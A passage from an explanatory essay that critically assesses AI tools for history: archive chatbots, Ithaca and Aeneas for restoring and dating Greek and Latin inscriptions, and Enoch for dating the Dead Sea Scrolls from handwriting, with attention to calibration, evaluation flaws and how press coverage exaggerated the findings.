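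Finn and Khosrowi consider the objection that people misunderstood archives and wrote unreliable history long before chatbots. They reply that assistants make the misunderstanding more serious. Someone who takes an assistant's account for plain fact is relying on a system that is harder to examine than a trained historian and, they argue, considerably more prone to error. They support the claim about errors with general research on chatbots, so it would be worth testing on the archive assistants themselves.

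Their evidence that users are confused is also thin, consisting mainly of online comments and press coverage. One commenter on LinkedIn was delighted that Archibot's knowledge was "not filtered, not opinionated". This is the belief that worries Finn and Khosrowi, but a few enthusiastic posts can't show how common it is.

Finn and Khosrowi propose that archives tell users how many documents an answer draws on and which part of the collection they come from, and that archives separate finding documents from interpreting them. An archive could also label the output a "document synthesis" instead of an answer, or return only a list of sources. Some assistants already mention possible bias in the documents and state that the answer rests only on them. Finn and Khosrowi doubt how much disclaimers help, and Warren and colleagues' experiment with confidence labels supports that doubt. Separating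 search from interpretation seems more promising because users who receive a list of documents have to open them, and a wrong document is usually easier to notice than a wrong sentence in a plausible account. A list can still mislead by omission if users assume it is complete.

### Who checks an answer about archaeology?

The archaeologist Eric Kansa, who directs technology at the data publisher Open Context, is more sceptical of language models in general. Kansa (2026) argues in *Archaeology in the AI Era* that they are most useful where something can catch their errors. A programming assistant can run its code and try again if it fails. There is no comparable test for a paragraph about an ancient city, and most people who read one out of curiosity won't spend an hour verifying it.

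His essay presents an argument rather than measurements, and some of its supporting claims are weaker than this central point. He emphasises that chatbots choose their words partly at random, but the models Hauser and colleagues tested still got about half of the questions wrong at temperature 0, the least random setting. He also writes that OpenAI has admitted that hallucinations are mathematically inevitable, but OpenAI concludes in its own summary that models can avoid them.

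Kansa also cites research by Shaw and Nave as showing that people would keep using AI summaries even if 80% of them contained errors. The research appears to be the Wharton work on "cognitive surrender", which measured how often people accepted wrong answers, not how many errors they would tolerate.

His account of what training loses is more helpful for the problem of inference. Training turns books and articles into statistical associations between tokens, and much of the link between a claim and its source disappears. A Seshat entry keeps the claim with its label, an explanation and a citation. A model trained on the same books might retain that Magadha had battle axes but not that the evidence describes a later army. It could then reproduce the claim correctly but have no basis for calling it an inference.

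Kansa's main example involves the opposite mistake. He searched for the age of the Great Sphinx at Giza, which Egyptologists date to around 2500 BCE. Microsoft's AI summary presented two very different dates as equally plausible, and Google's described the matter as "the subject of ongoing debate". Both summaries gave a fringe theory the same standing as the accepted date, perhaps because the theory is popular online. This is not overconfidence in the usual sense, and training a model to hedge more about the past could easily make the error more common. The model has to identify which questions specialists regard as open, and the number of web pages that argue about a question is a poor guide to that.

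Kansa doubts that regulators will do much about such errors, because archaeology is rarely a matter of life and death. Mistakes can still have lasting consequences. The US Advisory Council on Historic Preservation is working with Google on AI tools to speed up the reviews that federal law requires before a project affects historic places. Kansa objects that the council's announcement discusses efficiency but not the tools' limitations. If one of these tools reported that an area had no archaeological sites when nobody had looked for any, builders could destroy a site before anyone discovered the mistake.

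## Ithaca and Aeneas, which restore and date damaged inscriptions

Many ancient inscriptions have letters missing, and often nobody recorded where or when they were carved. Epigraphers restore the text and estimate its place and date, largely by comparing it with similar inscriptions. Google DeepMind and university researchers have developed two AI systems that do the same, Ithaca for ancient Greek (2022) and Aeneas for Latin (2025). A chatbot usually gives a single account, but these tools list several possible restorations and give probabilities for places and dates, so a historian can see when a second answer is nearly as likely as the first. The probabilities are useful only if they are roughly right, and most of the figures reported for both tools measure the accuracy of the answers rather than of the probabilities.

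### From a damaged text to probabilities

*Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks* (Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues, 2022) describes Ithaca, a model trained on 78,608 Greek inscriptions. The input is the surviving text, with a dash for each missing letter. Ithaca processes it both as letters and as words, since damage often leaves only part of a word. A transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, then computes 2,048 numbers for each position in the text. Three smaller networks turn these numbers into a restoration, a region and a date.

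To restore a gap, Ithaca computes a probability for every possible letter in each missing position. It fills in the most probable letter in any position, recalculates, and repeats until the gap is full, keeping up to 100 alternatives. It then lists the 20 most probable restorations in order. For a six-letter gap in an Athenian decree, it ranked "alliance", the accepted reading, first. "Assembly" and a word for a treaty between a state and a foreigner came next, and both are common in such decrees.

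For the region, Ithaca gives a probability to each of 84 parts of the ancient Mediterranean. For the date, it divides the years from 800 BCE to 800 CE into 160 decades and gives a probability to each. The training labels have the same form. If editors dated an inscription to 300–250 BCE, its label gives 20% to each of five decades, while an inscription from 305 BCE has a label with 100% in one decade. Training reduces the mismatch between the label's probabilities $t_k$ and Ithaca's probabilities $q_k$:

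$$D = \sum_{k=1}^{160} t_k \ln\frac{t_k}{q_k}$$

$D$ is zero if the two distributions are identical. If Ithaca assigned only 10% to each of the five decades and spread the remaining 50% over other decades, $D$ would be $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

A wide spread of dates can therefore mean either that the wording fits several periods or that editors dated similar texts only loosely. If editors always gave a certain kind of text a 50-year range, Ithaca would learn to spread its probability over 50 years, even if the wording could support a narrower date.

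### Parallels that a historian can check

Aeneas was trained on over 176,000 Latin inscriptions. According to Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025), it can also restore a gap of unknown length and use a photograph to help identify the province an inscription came from. Its main addition is a search for parallels, which are inscriptions that resemble the one under study.

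Aeneas converts each inscription into a list of numbers that reflects its wording, language, date, place and relation to other texts. It compares a new inscription's list with those in its database and returns the closest matches in order of similarity. Because it compares more than exact wording, it can find links that a keyword search would miss. Shaw (2025) reports in *The mysteries of Roman inscriptions are being solved* that when the team tested Aeneas on an altar from Mainz, Germany, it dated the altar to around 214 CE and placed it in the correct province. According to The Debrief's *Meet Aeneas, the AI Archaeologist*, it also picked out another altar from the same region, although nothing in the input connected the two.

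A historian can check a parallel because it is a real inscription. They can read it, decide whether the shared phrase is distinctive or common, and look up how scholars dated it. A probability of 60% alone gives them nothing comparable to examine. Parallels restore some of the connection between a claim and its source that, as Kansa argues, chatbots lose in training. However, the parts of Aeneas that produce the restoration and the date are separate from the part that finds parallels, so a convincing parallel doesn't prove that the prediction depended on it. Aeneas also produces saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most influenced a prediction.

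### The study with 23 specialists

Google DeepMind and its partners asked 23 historians who regularly work with inscriptions to restore, date and place texts from a set of 60. The historians first worked alone, then with parallel texts from Aeneas, or with both the parallels and its predictions. *AI for the ancient world* (Evans, 2025) adds that the historians ranged from master's students to professors and worked under a time constraint. In an earlier test of Ithaca, two graduate students averaged 50 restorations in two hours, or one every 2.4 minutes.

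The main measure of restoration is the character error rate, which is the number of letters one would have to change, add or delete to correct a restoration, divided by the length of the gap. Two wrong letters in a six-letter gap give an error rate of 33%. The figures for Ithaca come from Assael and colleagues. For Aeneas, the restoration results come from ZME Science's *Google's DeepMind builds AI that helps archaeologists piece together Roman writings* and the dating results from The Debrief.

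| Measure | Historians alone | Tool alone | Historians with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ithaca: character error rate | 59.6% | 26.3% | 18.3% |
| Ithaca: whole gap restored correctly | 25.3% | 61.8% | 71.7% |
| Aeneas: character error rate | 39% | above 21% | 21% |
| Aeneas: average distance from the recorded date | 31 years | 13 years | 14 years (with parallels) |

With either tool, historians restored text better than they did alone and better than the tool did alone. In dating, the parallels from Aeneas made historians as accurate as Aeneas, but no more accurate. The comparison with unaided historians needs some caution, because epigraphers normally have more time, and a time limit favors a tool that searches in seconds. If the participants returned to the same inscriptions with Aeneas's help, the second look may also have improved their answers. The recorded dates are historians' estimates,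 so part of the 31 years is disagreement between historians.

The participants' confidence rose by 44% on average. Some increase is appropriate because their accuracy improved, but the average doesn't indicate whether confidence rose more where Aeneas was right. Suppose Aeneas is right about 70 of 100 inscriptions, and historians' confidence averages 50 out of 100 before they see its output. If their confidence then rises to 72 for every inscription, the average increase is 44%. The same is true if it rises to 80 where Aeneas is right and to about 53 where it is wrong. The historians' confidence helps to identify the errors only in the second case.

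To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to report confidence separately for Aeneas's right and wrong predictions. The distinction matters because, in the experiments co-authored by Capraro, people with access to AI declined to answer far less often even though the AI was wrong. Epigraphers may resist bad suggestions better because they have more expertise and can test the parallels, but the 44% figure doesn't show whether they did.

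### Two dates for the Res Gestae

The *Res Gestae Divi Augusti* is the emperor Augustus' own account of his achievements. The best-known copy is on the walls of a temple in Ankara. Scholars disagree about whether it dates from his lifetime or from after his death in 14 CE, according to a press report quoted in Language Log's *AI for reconstructing degraded Latin text*. The text mentions many earlier events, whose dates could mislead a program that only searched the text for dates.

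Aeneas produced a distribution of possible dates with two peaks, a smaller one around 10–1 BCE and a larger one at 10–20 CE. Alison Cooley, a specialist on the inscription and co-author of the Aeneas study, says in the University of Warwick's *AI meets antiquity* that Aeneas "hedged its bets" just as scholars do.

A single date would have hidden this. Suppose, for illustration, that the earlier peak held 30% of the probability, centred on 5 BCE, and the later one 70%, centred on 15 CE. The most probable date would be 15 CE, but a reader who saw only that date would not know about the 30% chance of a much earlier one. The average would be about 9 CE, which falls between the peaks in a decade neither side of the debate favours. Adding a margin of error wouldn't help much, since "9 CE, give or take ten years" suggests the middle of the range is the most likely.

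Only the smaller peak, though, falls entirely on one side of Augustus' death. The larger one covers the last years of his life and the first years afterward, so it can't settle whether he was alive when the text was composed.

Aeneas's estimates are also not independent of scholars' judgments, because it learned from inscriptions they had already dated. Science News' *AI reveals new details about a famous Latin inscription* reports that the two peaks reflect similarities with texts from those two periods. A text drafted in one decade and revised in another would also resemble both. In the same article, Assael, who worked on both tools, calls the result "a new way of modeling historical uncertainty". That seems a fair description of the format, but one example can't show how often Aeneas gives two peaks when scholars disagree, or when they agree.

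### Why accuracy figures leave calibration open

Assael and colleagues evaluated Ithaca by its character error rate, how often it ranked the right answer first or near the top, and how far its dates were from the recorded ones. None of these measures shows whether its probabilities are calibrated, and neither do Google DeepMind's headline figures for Aeneas. Aeneas includes the right restoration in its top 20 suggestions for 73% of gaps of up to ten letters, or 58% if the length is unknown, and it identifies the right province out of 62 in 72% of cases.

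Ithaca's dating measure even ignores the shape of the distribution. It takes the average date $\bar{d}$ and compares it with the range that editors gave, from $a$ to $b$:

$$\text{error} = \begin{cases} a-\bar{d} & \text{if } \bar{d} < a \\ 0 & \text{if } a \leq \bar{d} \leq b \\ \bar{d}-b & \text{if } \bar{d} > b \end{cases}$$

Suppose that editors date an inscription to 300–250 BCE, and Ithaca assigns 50% probability to the decade 380–370 BCE and 50% to 180–170 BCE. The average is 275 BCE, which falls within the editors' range, so the error is zero even though Ithaca assigned no probability to that range. Averaging would also reduce a two-peaked answer, like the one for the Res Gestae, to a single date between the peaks.

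Ithaca's average dating error was 29.3 years but the median was only 3, so most of its dates were close and a few were very far off. A historian would want to know which dates were far off, and a calibrated distribution would help by being wide for those inscriptions.

To check this, researchers could take the range of dates that contains 90% of the probability for each inscription and count how often the true date falls inside. *Probabilistic Dating of Historical Manuscripts via Evidential Deep Regression* (2026) did this for dates based on handwriting and found that the 90% ranges from three methods contained the true date 92.6%, 88.2% and 79.7% of the time. The check is harder for inscriptions when the recorded date is itself a range of 50 years. Restorations and regions are simpler to check because a deliberately hidden word has one right answer and each inscription has one recorded region.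 Researchers could compute the expected calibration error for both from the tests they already run.

One of Ithaca's design choices makes such a check more important. Assael and colleagues used label smoothing, which moves 10% of the probability in a training label from the right answer to all the possible answers equally. They did this partly to give historians "a smoother distribution of predicted hypotheses". If there is truly a 60% chance that a text comes from Delphi, a model that fits smoothed labels for 84 regions perfectly would state

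$$0.9 \times 0.6 + \frac{0.1}{84} \approx 0.54$$

and so be underconfident by about six points. Neural networks often err in the other direction, as Guo and colleagues found with image classifiers, so the smoothing may bring the probabilities closer to the truth or take them past it. The appearance of caution is partly built in, and only a calibration test could show whether the amount is right.

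### Formulas are easier than names

Both tools work by finding patterns, and inscriptions contain many fixed phrases. A Roman epitaph may open with a standard dedication, followed by the dead person's name and age. If half of the dedication is missing, a model can infer the rest from thousands of other stones. Those stones are very little help in working out this person's name or whether they died at 31 or 34. Like the birthdays that Kalai and colleagues discuss, such details follow no pattern that a model could learn.

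In a single informal test, Jason Colavito, an independent researcher, gave Aeneas about two-thirds of a complete first-century inscription from Germany. He told The Debrief that it identified the style and approximate date and filled in common words correctly, but that the names and numbers were "not even close". *BIRD* (2025) also found that restoration of Chinese bronze inscriptions was strongest in formulaic passages. Names are sometimes recoverable, for example if the same person appears elsewhere in the text or if the length of the gap rules out most candidates.

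Average accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to how well a tool restores the parts that historians most want to recover. If a tool restored 90% of formulaic gaps and 20% of names, and 80% of the gaps were formulaic and the rest were names, its overall accuracy would be 76%. For a name, a good tool should spread its probability thinly over many candidates. But a list of 20 possible names can look exhaustive even if it omits the right one. Even across all kinds of text, Ithaca's top 20 restorations omitted the right one for more than a fifth of the test gaps.

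Anne Rogerson, a Latin scholar at the University of Sydney who didn't work on Aeneas, says in the report quoted by Language Log that Aeneas may help less with a truly unique inscription. She doesn't expect this to matter often, because most inscriptions are formulaic. Her view is reasonable for routine cataloguing, but an unusual inscription is more likely to change what historians think.

A later test suggests how much Ithaca depends on familiar text. *Apollo Restore* (McGovern, Dolganov and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 1,482 inscriptions from a different collection. Ithaca's top 20 suggestions included the right restoration for 43% of gaps of up to ten letters, compared with the 78.3% that Assael and colleagues had reported. When the test included gaps of up to 20 letters and gave each length equal weight, the figure fell to 24%. The paper's own system scored 61% and 39% on the same two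 measures. Its developers, most of whom work at the AI company Mistral or at research institutes, have an interest in showing that it is better.

McGovern and colleagues argue that earlier scores were inflated by very short gaps, which experts can fill without help. That can't explain the drop from 78.3% to 43%, because Assael and colleagues had already given equal weight to each gap length from one to ten letters. The choice of texts may explain more. To guard against memorisation, McGovern and colleagues removed any inscription that shared a run of 25 letters with Ithaca's training data. This is sensible, but it also removes inscriptions that repeat a long formula, which are the easiest to restore. The true figure for everyday work is probably between 43% and 78.3%.

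### When the labels are conjectures

Editors print restored letters in square brackets so that readers can tell what survives on the stone from what someone has inferred. Assael and colleagues kept these restorations in Ithaca's training text to give it more material, so some of what it learned about Greek inscriptions reflects what earlier editors thought the missing text said.

Training on editors' restorations can inflate a probability without changing the best answer. Suppose that a phrase survives intact on ten stones, six with one ending and four with another, and editors restore the more common ending on 40 broken stones. That ending now appears in 46 of the 50 cases in the training text. A model that learned these frequencies perfectly would give it a probability of 92%, while the surviving letters support only 60%. The model's first choice would be the same either way, so a test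 of first answers would not reveal the problem, though a calibration test limited to surviving letters would.

Assael and colleagues discuss the danger of "history from square brackets", in which scholars treat a restoration as established fact and build on it. They reply that Ithaca avoids this because it offers suggestions and never claims certainty, and that editors' conjectures are the kind of plausible result it is meant to produce. This defence works well for the ranked list but is less convincing for the probabilities, because a historian who sees 92% will probably assume that it measures the evidence rather than the habits of earlier editors.

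Treating scholars' conjectures as correct answers can also distort measurements of a model's accuracy. When Assael and colleagues applied Ithaca to a decree with 378 missing letters, they counted 45 mistakes by comparing its restoration with a respected modern edition. The original letters are lost, so some of those 45 could be the editors' errors. Ithaca's main test avoids this problem by hiding undamaged text. *Text Restoration of Ancient Documents with Language Models* (2026) follows the same principle because a scholar's restoration may not match the original wording.

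Dates have the same weakness, and Ithaca provides the best evidence that a model can sometimes overcome it. Scholars long dated a group of Athenian decrees to before 446/5 BCE because the letter sigma in them has three bars. In 1990, photographic enhancement and laser scanning confirmed that one of these decrees dates from 418 BCE, not 458, and historians have since given others later dates. Assael and colleagues removed the disputed decrees from the training data and asked Ithaca to date them. Its dates differed from the revised ones by an average of 5 years, compared with 27 years for the traditional dates. For the decree of Kleinias, on the collection of tribute, the traditional date is 448/7 BCE, the revised date is 425/4 and Ithaca's is 424.

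Ithaca reads transcribed text, so it couldn't apply the sigma rule itself. But removing decrees with early labels made the remaining Athenian ones later on average, which may have pushed its predictions later. It dated every disputed decree to 433 BCE or later. The revised dates are also mostly scholars' conclusions, so the result shows that the wording fits the new view better than the old one, but not that the new view is correct.

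Specialists outside the project have mostly welcomed Aeneas as a research aid while doubting its restorations. Evans, a historian at Macquarie University, thinks filling gaps of unknown length may be its most exciting feature but is probably the least useful in practice. He compares it to speculative restoration by a human expert, which can equally lead "the unwary to unsafe conclusions". The developers largely agree about how to use Aeneas. Thea Sommerschield, who co-led both projects, told Shaw that it doesn't replace the work historians do now, and Evans credits the team for saying frankly that it offers starting points.

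The risk increases once a suggestion is published. A historian may see 20 candidates with their probabilities, but a printed edition usually has room for only one restoration in brackets. *Stoicheia* (2026), which presents another model for Greek texts, warns that a fluent restoration can enter the scholarly record and be cited as if it rested on evidence. Experts may not always object. In a blind study by McGovern and colleagues, they judged the system's restorations at least as good as human ones in 77% of cases. If later developers train on editions that include such restorations, the next model will be more confident in them, even though no new letters have been found. Editors could limit this by recording which restorations came from a tool, along with their probabilities and the main alternatives, so that developers can exclude those restorations from the training text.

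## Enoch, which dates the Dead Sea Scrolls from handwriting

Ithaca and Aeneas estimate a date from the wording of a text, while Enoch, a program developed at the University of Groningen, uses only the shapes of the handwriting. It dates the Dead Sea Scrolls, about 1,000 ancient Jewish manuscripts that include the oldest known copies of books of the Hebrew Bible. In *Dating ancient manuscripts using radiocarbon and AI-based writing style analysis*, Popović, Dhali and colleagues (2025) report that Enoch's dates differ from radiocarbon dates by about 30 years on average, and that scrolls are often older than scholars had assumed. But they trained and tested the program on only 24 dated manuscripts, and radiocarbon gives only a range of years for each one.

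### Why most scrolls have no firm date

Only some of the oldest manuscripts, from the fifth and fourth centuries BCE, and some of the youngest, from the late first and early second centuries CE, carry a calendar date. Most of the scrolls fall in between. Archaeologists often date an object by the layer of soil around it, but most scrolls have no such record. Palaeographers, who study ancient handwriting, therefore arranged the scripts in a sequence and estimated how quickly they changed. Eibert Tigchelaar, one of Enoch's developers, explains in The Times of Israel's *New study revolutionizes Dead Sea Scrolls dating, might rewrite Israel's history* that palaeographers assumed slow change at first and faster change under the Hasmonean dynasty, which rose in the mid-second century BCE.

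Radiocarbon dating offers a physical check. Living things absorb carbon-14, which decays after they die, so the amount left in parchment indicates when the animal died. The level in the atmosphere has varied over time, so laboratories use a reference curve to convert each measurement to calendar years. (They also call this calibration, but in a different sense from calibrating confidence.) The curve rises and falls, so a single measurement can fit two separate periods, producing a date distribution with two peaks.

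Popović and colleagues took samples from 30 manuscripts and first removed fatty contaminants. According to Prisco's CNN report, *AI analysis of ancient handwriting gives new age estimates*, scholars in the 1950s had applied castor oil to make the writing legible, and the oil made earlier samples look too young. The team obtained 27 valid dates and used 24 of the manuscripts to train Enoch.

Where a result had two peaks, the researchers used palaeographers' knowledge of the script to choose one and discarded the other. This is reasonable, since the script may clearly fit one period better. But it means that Enoch's training dates depend partly on the expertise that Enoch is supposed to correct. It also removes uncertainty from the training data. If the discarded peak had held 40% of the probability, for example, Enoch would learn from a date that left it out.

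### From ink to a date

Enoch produces a date in four steps:

1. A neural network called BiNet separates the ink from the background, using images taken at several wavelengths. The result is black writing on white, which keeps the texture of the parchment from influencing the date. The 24 manuscripts yielded 75 such images, typically with 150 to 200 characters each.
2. The program measures the handwriting in two ways. It records the angles along the edges of the ink, which capture how the strokes curve. It also compares pieces of letters with a catalogue of typical shapes and counts how often each shape occurs.
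3. A statistical method condenses these measurements into 20 numbers by combining those that tend to vary together.
4. Bayesian ridge regression converts the 20 numbers into a distribution over dates.

Ordinary regression multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, and chooses the weights that bring the total closest to the known dates. With 20 weights and 24 manuscripts, it could match the known dates almost perfectly by exploiting quirks of individual scribes, and then do badly on a new scroll. Ridge regression discourages this by penalising large weights. If manuscript $i$ has the date $d_i$ and measurements $x_{i1}$ to $x_{i20}$, it minimises

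$$\sum_i \Bigl(d_i - w_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{20} w_j x_{ij}\Bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{20} w_j^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The Bayesian version considers many sets of weights, each according to how well it fits the data, instead of a single best set. It can therefore give a spread of dates, as Aeneas does, and the spread should widen for handwriting unlike the training examples.

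Popović and colleagues also trained Enoch on slightly distorted copies of the images. This makes it less sensitive to quirks of any single image but adds no new dated manuscripts. The team avoided larger neural networks for the dating step because they had so little data, and because palaeographers might reasonably object to a model trained on unrelated material.

### How well Enoch matched radiocarbon

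In one test, the team trained Enoch on 62 of the 75 images and had it date the other 13. Its date distributions overlapped the radiocarbon distributions by 85.14%. All 75 images came from 24 manuscripts, so Enoch had probably trained on other samples of the same handwriting with the same date. The test may therefore measure how well Enoch recognises familiar handwriting, which is easier than dating unfamiliar handwriting. The same limitation applies to another of the team's examples, in which Enoch gave similar dates to 4Q259 and 4Q319. These are two parts of one manuscript, and Enoch had trained on the first.

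A leave-one-out test is stricter. The researchers omitted a manuscript, trained on the rest, and predicted the date of the omitted one. The average error was 30.7 years, or 27.9 if they ignored small secondary peaks in the radiocarbon results. The date ranges overlapped by 88.8% on average.

The 88.8% overlap measures how closely Enoch's date ranges match radiocarbon's, not how often Enoch was right. If radiocarbon gives 230–160 BCE and Enoch gives 220–200 BCE, Enoch's range lies entirely inside radiocarbon's, but it would miss the true date if the scribe wrote in 165 BCE. Popović and colleagues also used 2σ ranges for radiocarbon, which should contain the true date about 95% of the time, but 1σ ranges for Enoch, which should contain it about 68% of the time.

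On average, Enoch's ranges began 6.4 years later than the radiocarbon ranges and ended 38.4 years earlier. Their midpoints were therefore about 16 years earlier, so Enoch's dates tend to be even older than the radiocarbon dates it was trained on.

### What an average error of 30 years means

The University of Groningen's press release, *Dead Sea Scrolls older than previously thought* (2025), describes the average error as "an uncertainty of some 30 years (plus and minus)". A reader could easily take this to mean that the true date almost always falls within 30 years of the estimate.

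As an illustration, suppose that Enoch's errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero. The average error is then $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80σ, so an average of 30 years implies

$$\sigma = \frac{30}{0.798} \approx 37.6 \text{ years}, \qquad 1.96\,\sigma \approx 74 \text{ years}$$

If the errors were normally distributed, a 95% range would extend about 74 years either way, or about 147 years in all, and a range of 30 years either way would contain the date only about 57% of the time. The real errors may not be normal, and a few very large ones would make the average error even less informative, as they did for Ithaca.

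These errors are also measured against radiocarbon dates, not the true dates. If the radiocarbon dates are wrong at random, some of the 30 years is their error, and Enoch is more accurate than that figure suggests. But if they are all 40 years too old, Enoch will learn to give dates that are 40 years too old as well, and the average error will not include those 40 years.

To test a 95% range, researchers need to count how often it contains the date, but 24 manuscripts are too few to give a reliable answer. As a second illustration, suppose that a method's "95%" ranges really contain the date only 85% of the time. The probability of at most one miss in 24 is

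$$0.85^{24} + 24 \times 0.15 \times 0.85^{23} \approx 0.020 + 0.086 = 0.106$$

This overconfident method misses three times as often as it should, yet it would look well calibrated in about one in ten tests on 24 manuscripts. With 240 manuscripts, it would do that well (at most 12 misses) in only about one in a million tests. Even if a method had no misses on 24 manuscripts, its true miss rate could be as high as about 12%. For most scrolls, no one knows the true date, so researchers can check only whether Enoch's range agrees with another estimate.

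### The 79% judged realistic

Popović and colleagues then had Enoch date 135 scrolls that had no radiocarbon date. Palaeographers on the team judged 107 of the dates (79%) realistic, 13 too old and 11 too young, and were undecided about the other four.

This result is somewhat reassuring, because a program that had learned nothing about the script would probably have produced many absurd dates, and Enoch didn't. But the palaeographers can't settle whether Enoch's dates are right, because the tool is meant to correct palaeography. If the traditional date of a scroll is 80 years too young, they might reject a correct date from Enoch as too old and accept one that repeats the old mistake. If they had already accepted the new radiocarbon chronology, their judgement would not be an independent check on it.

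The team recognised this weakness when deciding how to train Enoch. They didn't use palaeographers' dates because they considered it "too risky", given the lack of consensus on individual manuscripts. An expert may be able to spot a date that is 200 years off but not settle a difference of 50. The evaluation could therefore catch large errors, but it is a weak test of the revisions of 50 to 100 years that Popović described to CNN.

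The paper's significance test doesn't help much either. Popović and colleagues argue that a guess would hit the right 25-year period 5% of the time, but their p-value of 4.44 × 10⁻¹² corresponds to a test against 50%. Neither 5% nor 50% is a good baseline, because a program that dated every scroll to about 100 BCE might also receive many "realistic" verdicts. A better test would mix Enoch's dates with copies shifted by 50 or 100 years and ask outside palaeographers to judge them without knowing which were which. If they accepted the shifted dates nearly as often, the 79% would be very weak evidence that Enoch's dates are accurate.

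Popović suggested that poor images may explain some of the unrealistic dates, according to Israel Hayom's *Dead Sea Scrolls get jaw dropping twist due to AI time machine* (2025). That explanation is plausible, but it would help users only if they could identify the unreliable images before seeing the dates. It would also be useful to know whether Enoch gave wider date ranges for the 28 scrolls with unrealistic dates.

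### Can Enoch be more precise than radiocarbon?

The University of Groningen claims in its release that Enoch is "even more precise than direct radiocarbon dating" between 300 and 50 BCE. This is possible even though Enoch was trained on radiocarbon dates. If handwriting changes steadily, a line fitted through many uncertain dates can be more reliable than any one of them, because random errors partly cancel out. The script may also help to decide between two radiocarbon peaks.

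This works only for errors that differ from one manuscript to the next. An error shared by all the radiocarbon dates wouldn't cancel out, nor would a mistaken assumption that palaeographers used to choose between peaks. There is also a limit to how closely handwriting can track time. Nongbri (2025), in *New Radiocarbon Analysis of the Dead Sea Scrolls*, notes that some Egyptian scribes worked for more than 30 years, and an older scribe may keep using letter forms learned in youth.

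The evidence doesn't support the university's claim. In the paper, Popović and colleagues say that Enoch's estimates have "improved granularity" in this period. They also call radiocarbon ranges "evidently superior" to dates from handwriting, and give this as their reason for showing Enoch at 1σ and radiocarbon at 2σ. But a 1σ range is about half as wide as a 2σ range from the same normal distribution, so Enoch's ranges would look narrower even if both methods were equally precise.

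At the same confidence level, radiocarbon can give a narrower range than Enoch. The accepted 2σ radiocarbon range for 4Q114, a copy of part of the Book of Daniel, is 230–160 BCE, or 70 years, while the 95% range in the illustration above is 147 years. To show that Enoch is more accurate than radiocarbon, the team would need manuscripts whose dates are known from some other source, because agreement with radiocarbon can't show this.

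The claim influenced how others understood the study. Charlotte Hempel, a Hebrew Bible scholar who was not involved, told CNN that the AI seemed to give a narrower date range within the radiocarbon range. She wondered whether this meant greater precision, which she said would be "extremely exciting".

### From the paper to the news

Other findings also changed between the paper and the press coverage. The table compares the paper and the university's release with CNN's report, DW's *Dead Sea Scrolls older than previously thought says AI* (2025) and Live Science's *AI analysis suggests Dead Sea Scrolls are older than scientists thought*.

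| Finding | Paper | University release | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 held-back images | 85.14% overlap with radiocarbon distributions | No figure | Prisco: "correctly guessed the age 85% of the time" |
| 135 undated scrolls | 79% realistic, according to palaeographers on the team | Palaeographers evaluated the dates; no figure | DW: "79% accuracy"; Live Science: agreed with scholars' estimates 79% of the time |
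| Precision, 300–50 BCE | "improved granularity" | "even more precise than direct radiocarbon dating" | Prisco: narrower ranges "in a number of cases" |
| Age of the scrolls | "often older than traditionally assumed" | "older than previously thought" | Prisco and Live Science: "may be older" |

CNN attributes the 85% claim to Popović, so the change may not have come from journalists. DW reported "79% accuracy", which presents an opinion about plausibility as a measurement against known dates. Readers of Live Science's version may conclude that Enoch mostly confirmed the traditional dates, but the study's main claim is that scrolls are often older than that.

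CNN and Live Science were more cautious about the age of the scrolls than the university's headline, so the wording did not simply get stronger at each stage. The paper itself contains some of the boldest language, including a claim that its results "dismantle unsubstantiated historical suppositions". Popović, Dhali and colleagues (2024) mentioned Enoch's improved granularity in the abstract of their preprint, which had the same title, but they moderated this point by leaving it out of the published abstract.

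Nongbri considers the new radiocarbon results more important than the AI. In 17 of the 26 cases he counts, the radiocarbon range at least partly overlaps the traditional date, and in the other nine it does not. Most of the differences point to an earlier date. But palaeographers sometimes gave ranges as short as 30 years, and Nongbri argues that more sensible ranges of a century would overlap more often. Some of the apparent revision to the traditional dates therefore reflects human experts' overconfidence.

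### Daniel and Ecclesiastes

Enoch's most disputed date is for 4Q114, which contains text from Daniel 8–11. That text refers to the desecration of the Jerusalem Temple in 167 BCE, so most scholars think the author wrote it in the 160s. In Bible History Daily's *Can AI Date the Dead Sea Scrolls?*, the epigrapher Christopher Rollston says that Enoch's range of 230–160 BCE is "much too high", meaning too early, and that this is the one case where scholars can really check Enoch's dating.

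However, that range came from radiocarbon, not Enoch. Live Science made the same mistake, and so did the specialist blog PaleoJudaica, which corrected itself a day later in *Still more on the AI redating of 4QDanielc* (2026). If the objection exposed an error in this radiocarbon date alone, it would give little evidence about how well Enoch reads handwriting, but a fault common to all the radiocarbon dates would carry over into every date Enoch produces.

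PaleoJudaica's *More on AI Enoch's dating of the DSS* (2025) replies to Rollston that the range still includes the accepted date. The range barely includes it, since only seven of its 70 years come after 167 BCE. If the probability were spread evenly across the range, those seven years would hold 10% of the probability. At that rate, the true date should fall in the latest tenth of the range by chance for two or three of the 27 radiocarbon dates, so this case alone isn't evidence of an error.

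Torleif Elgvin, who also works on the scrolls, raises a more serious objection in a comment on Nongbri's post. He writes that 4Q114 is a copy, not the author's original, so in his view it can't date from before 160 BCE. He suspects that the radiocarbon dates are generally too early because converting measurements from the Levant to calendar years is uncertain. He had sent these concerns to Maruf Dhali, a co-author, before publication. Nongbri, who wasn't part of the team, replies that the study used a newer reference curve that is said to correct at least part of this problem, and that the measurements for 4Q114 agree closely. Close agreement makes a large random error less likely, but the measurements would still share any error in the curve.

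In their results, Popović and colleagues say only that the date range for 4Q114 "overlaps" with the period when Daniel's author presumably wrote. By the end of the paper, they say the date helps to "establish" that the fragment comes from the author's time. Tabor (2025), in *Dating the Dead Sea Scrolls*, complains of sensational reports that went much further and claimed the study had dated Daniel's prophecy to the sixth century BCE.

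The Ecclesiastes manuscript, 4Q109, is a better example of what Enoch adds, because its new date comes from the handwriting alone. Palaeographers had dated it to 175–125 BCE, while Enoch's estimate is 300–240 BCE, Popović told CNN. The paper concludes that this fragment, too, dates from the time of the book's author. Yet it cites scholars who tentatively date the book to the end of the third century BCE, after Enoch's range ends. If both dates were right, the copy would be older than the book. With the illustrative 95% range of 74 years either way, the copy could date from 344 to 196 BCE. That range includes the end of the third century, but it can't establish that the scribe and the author were contemporaries.

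### The remaining objections

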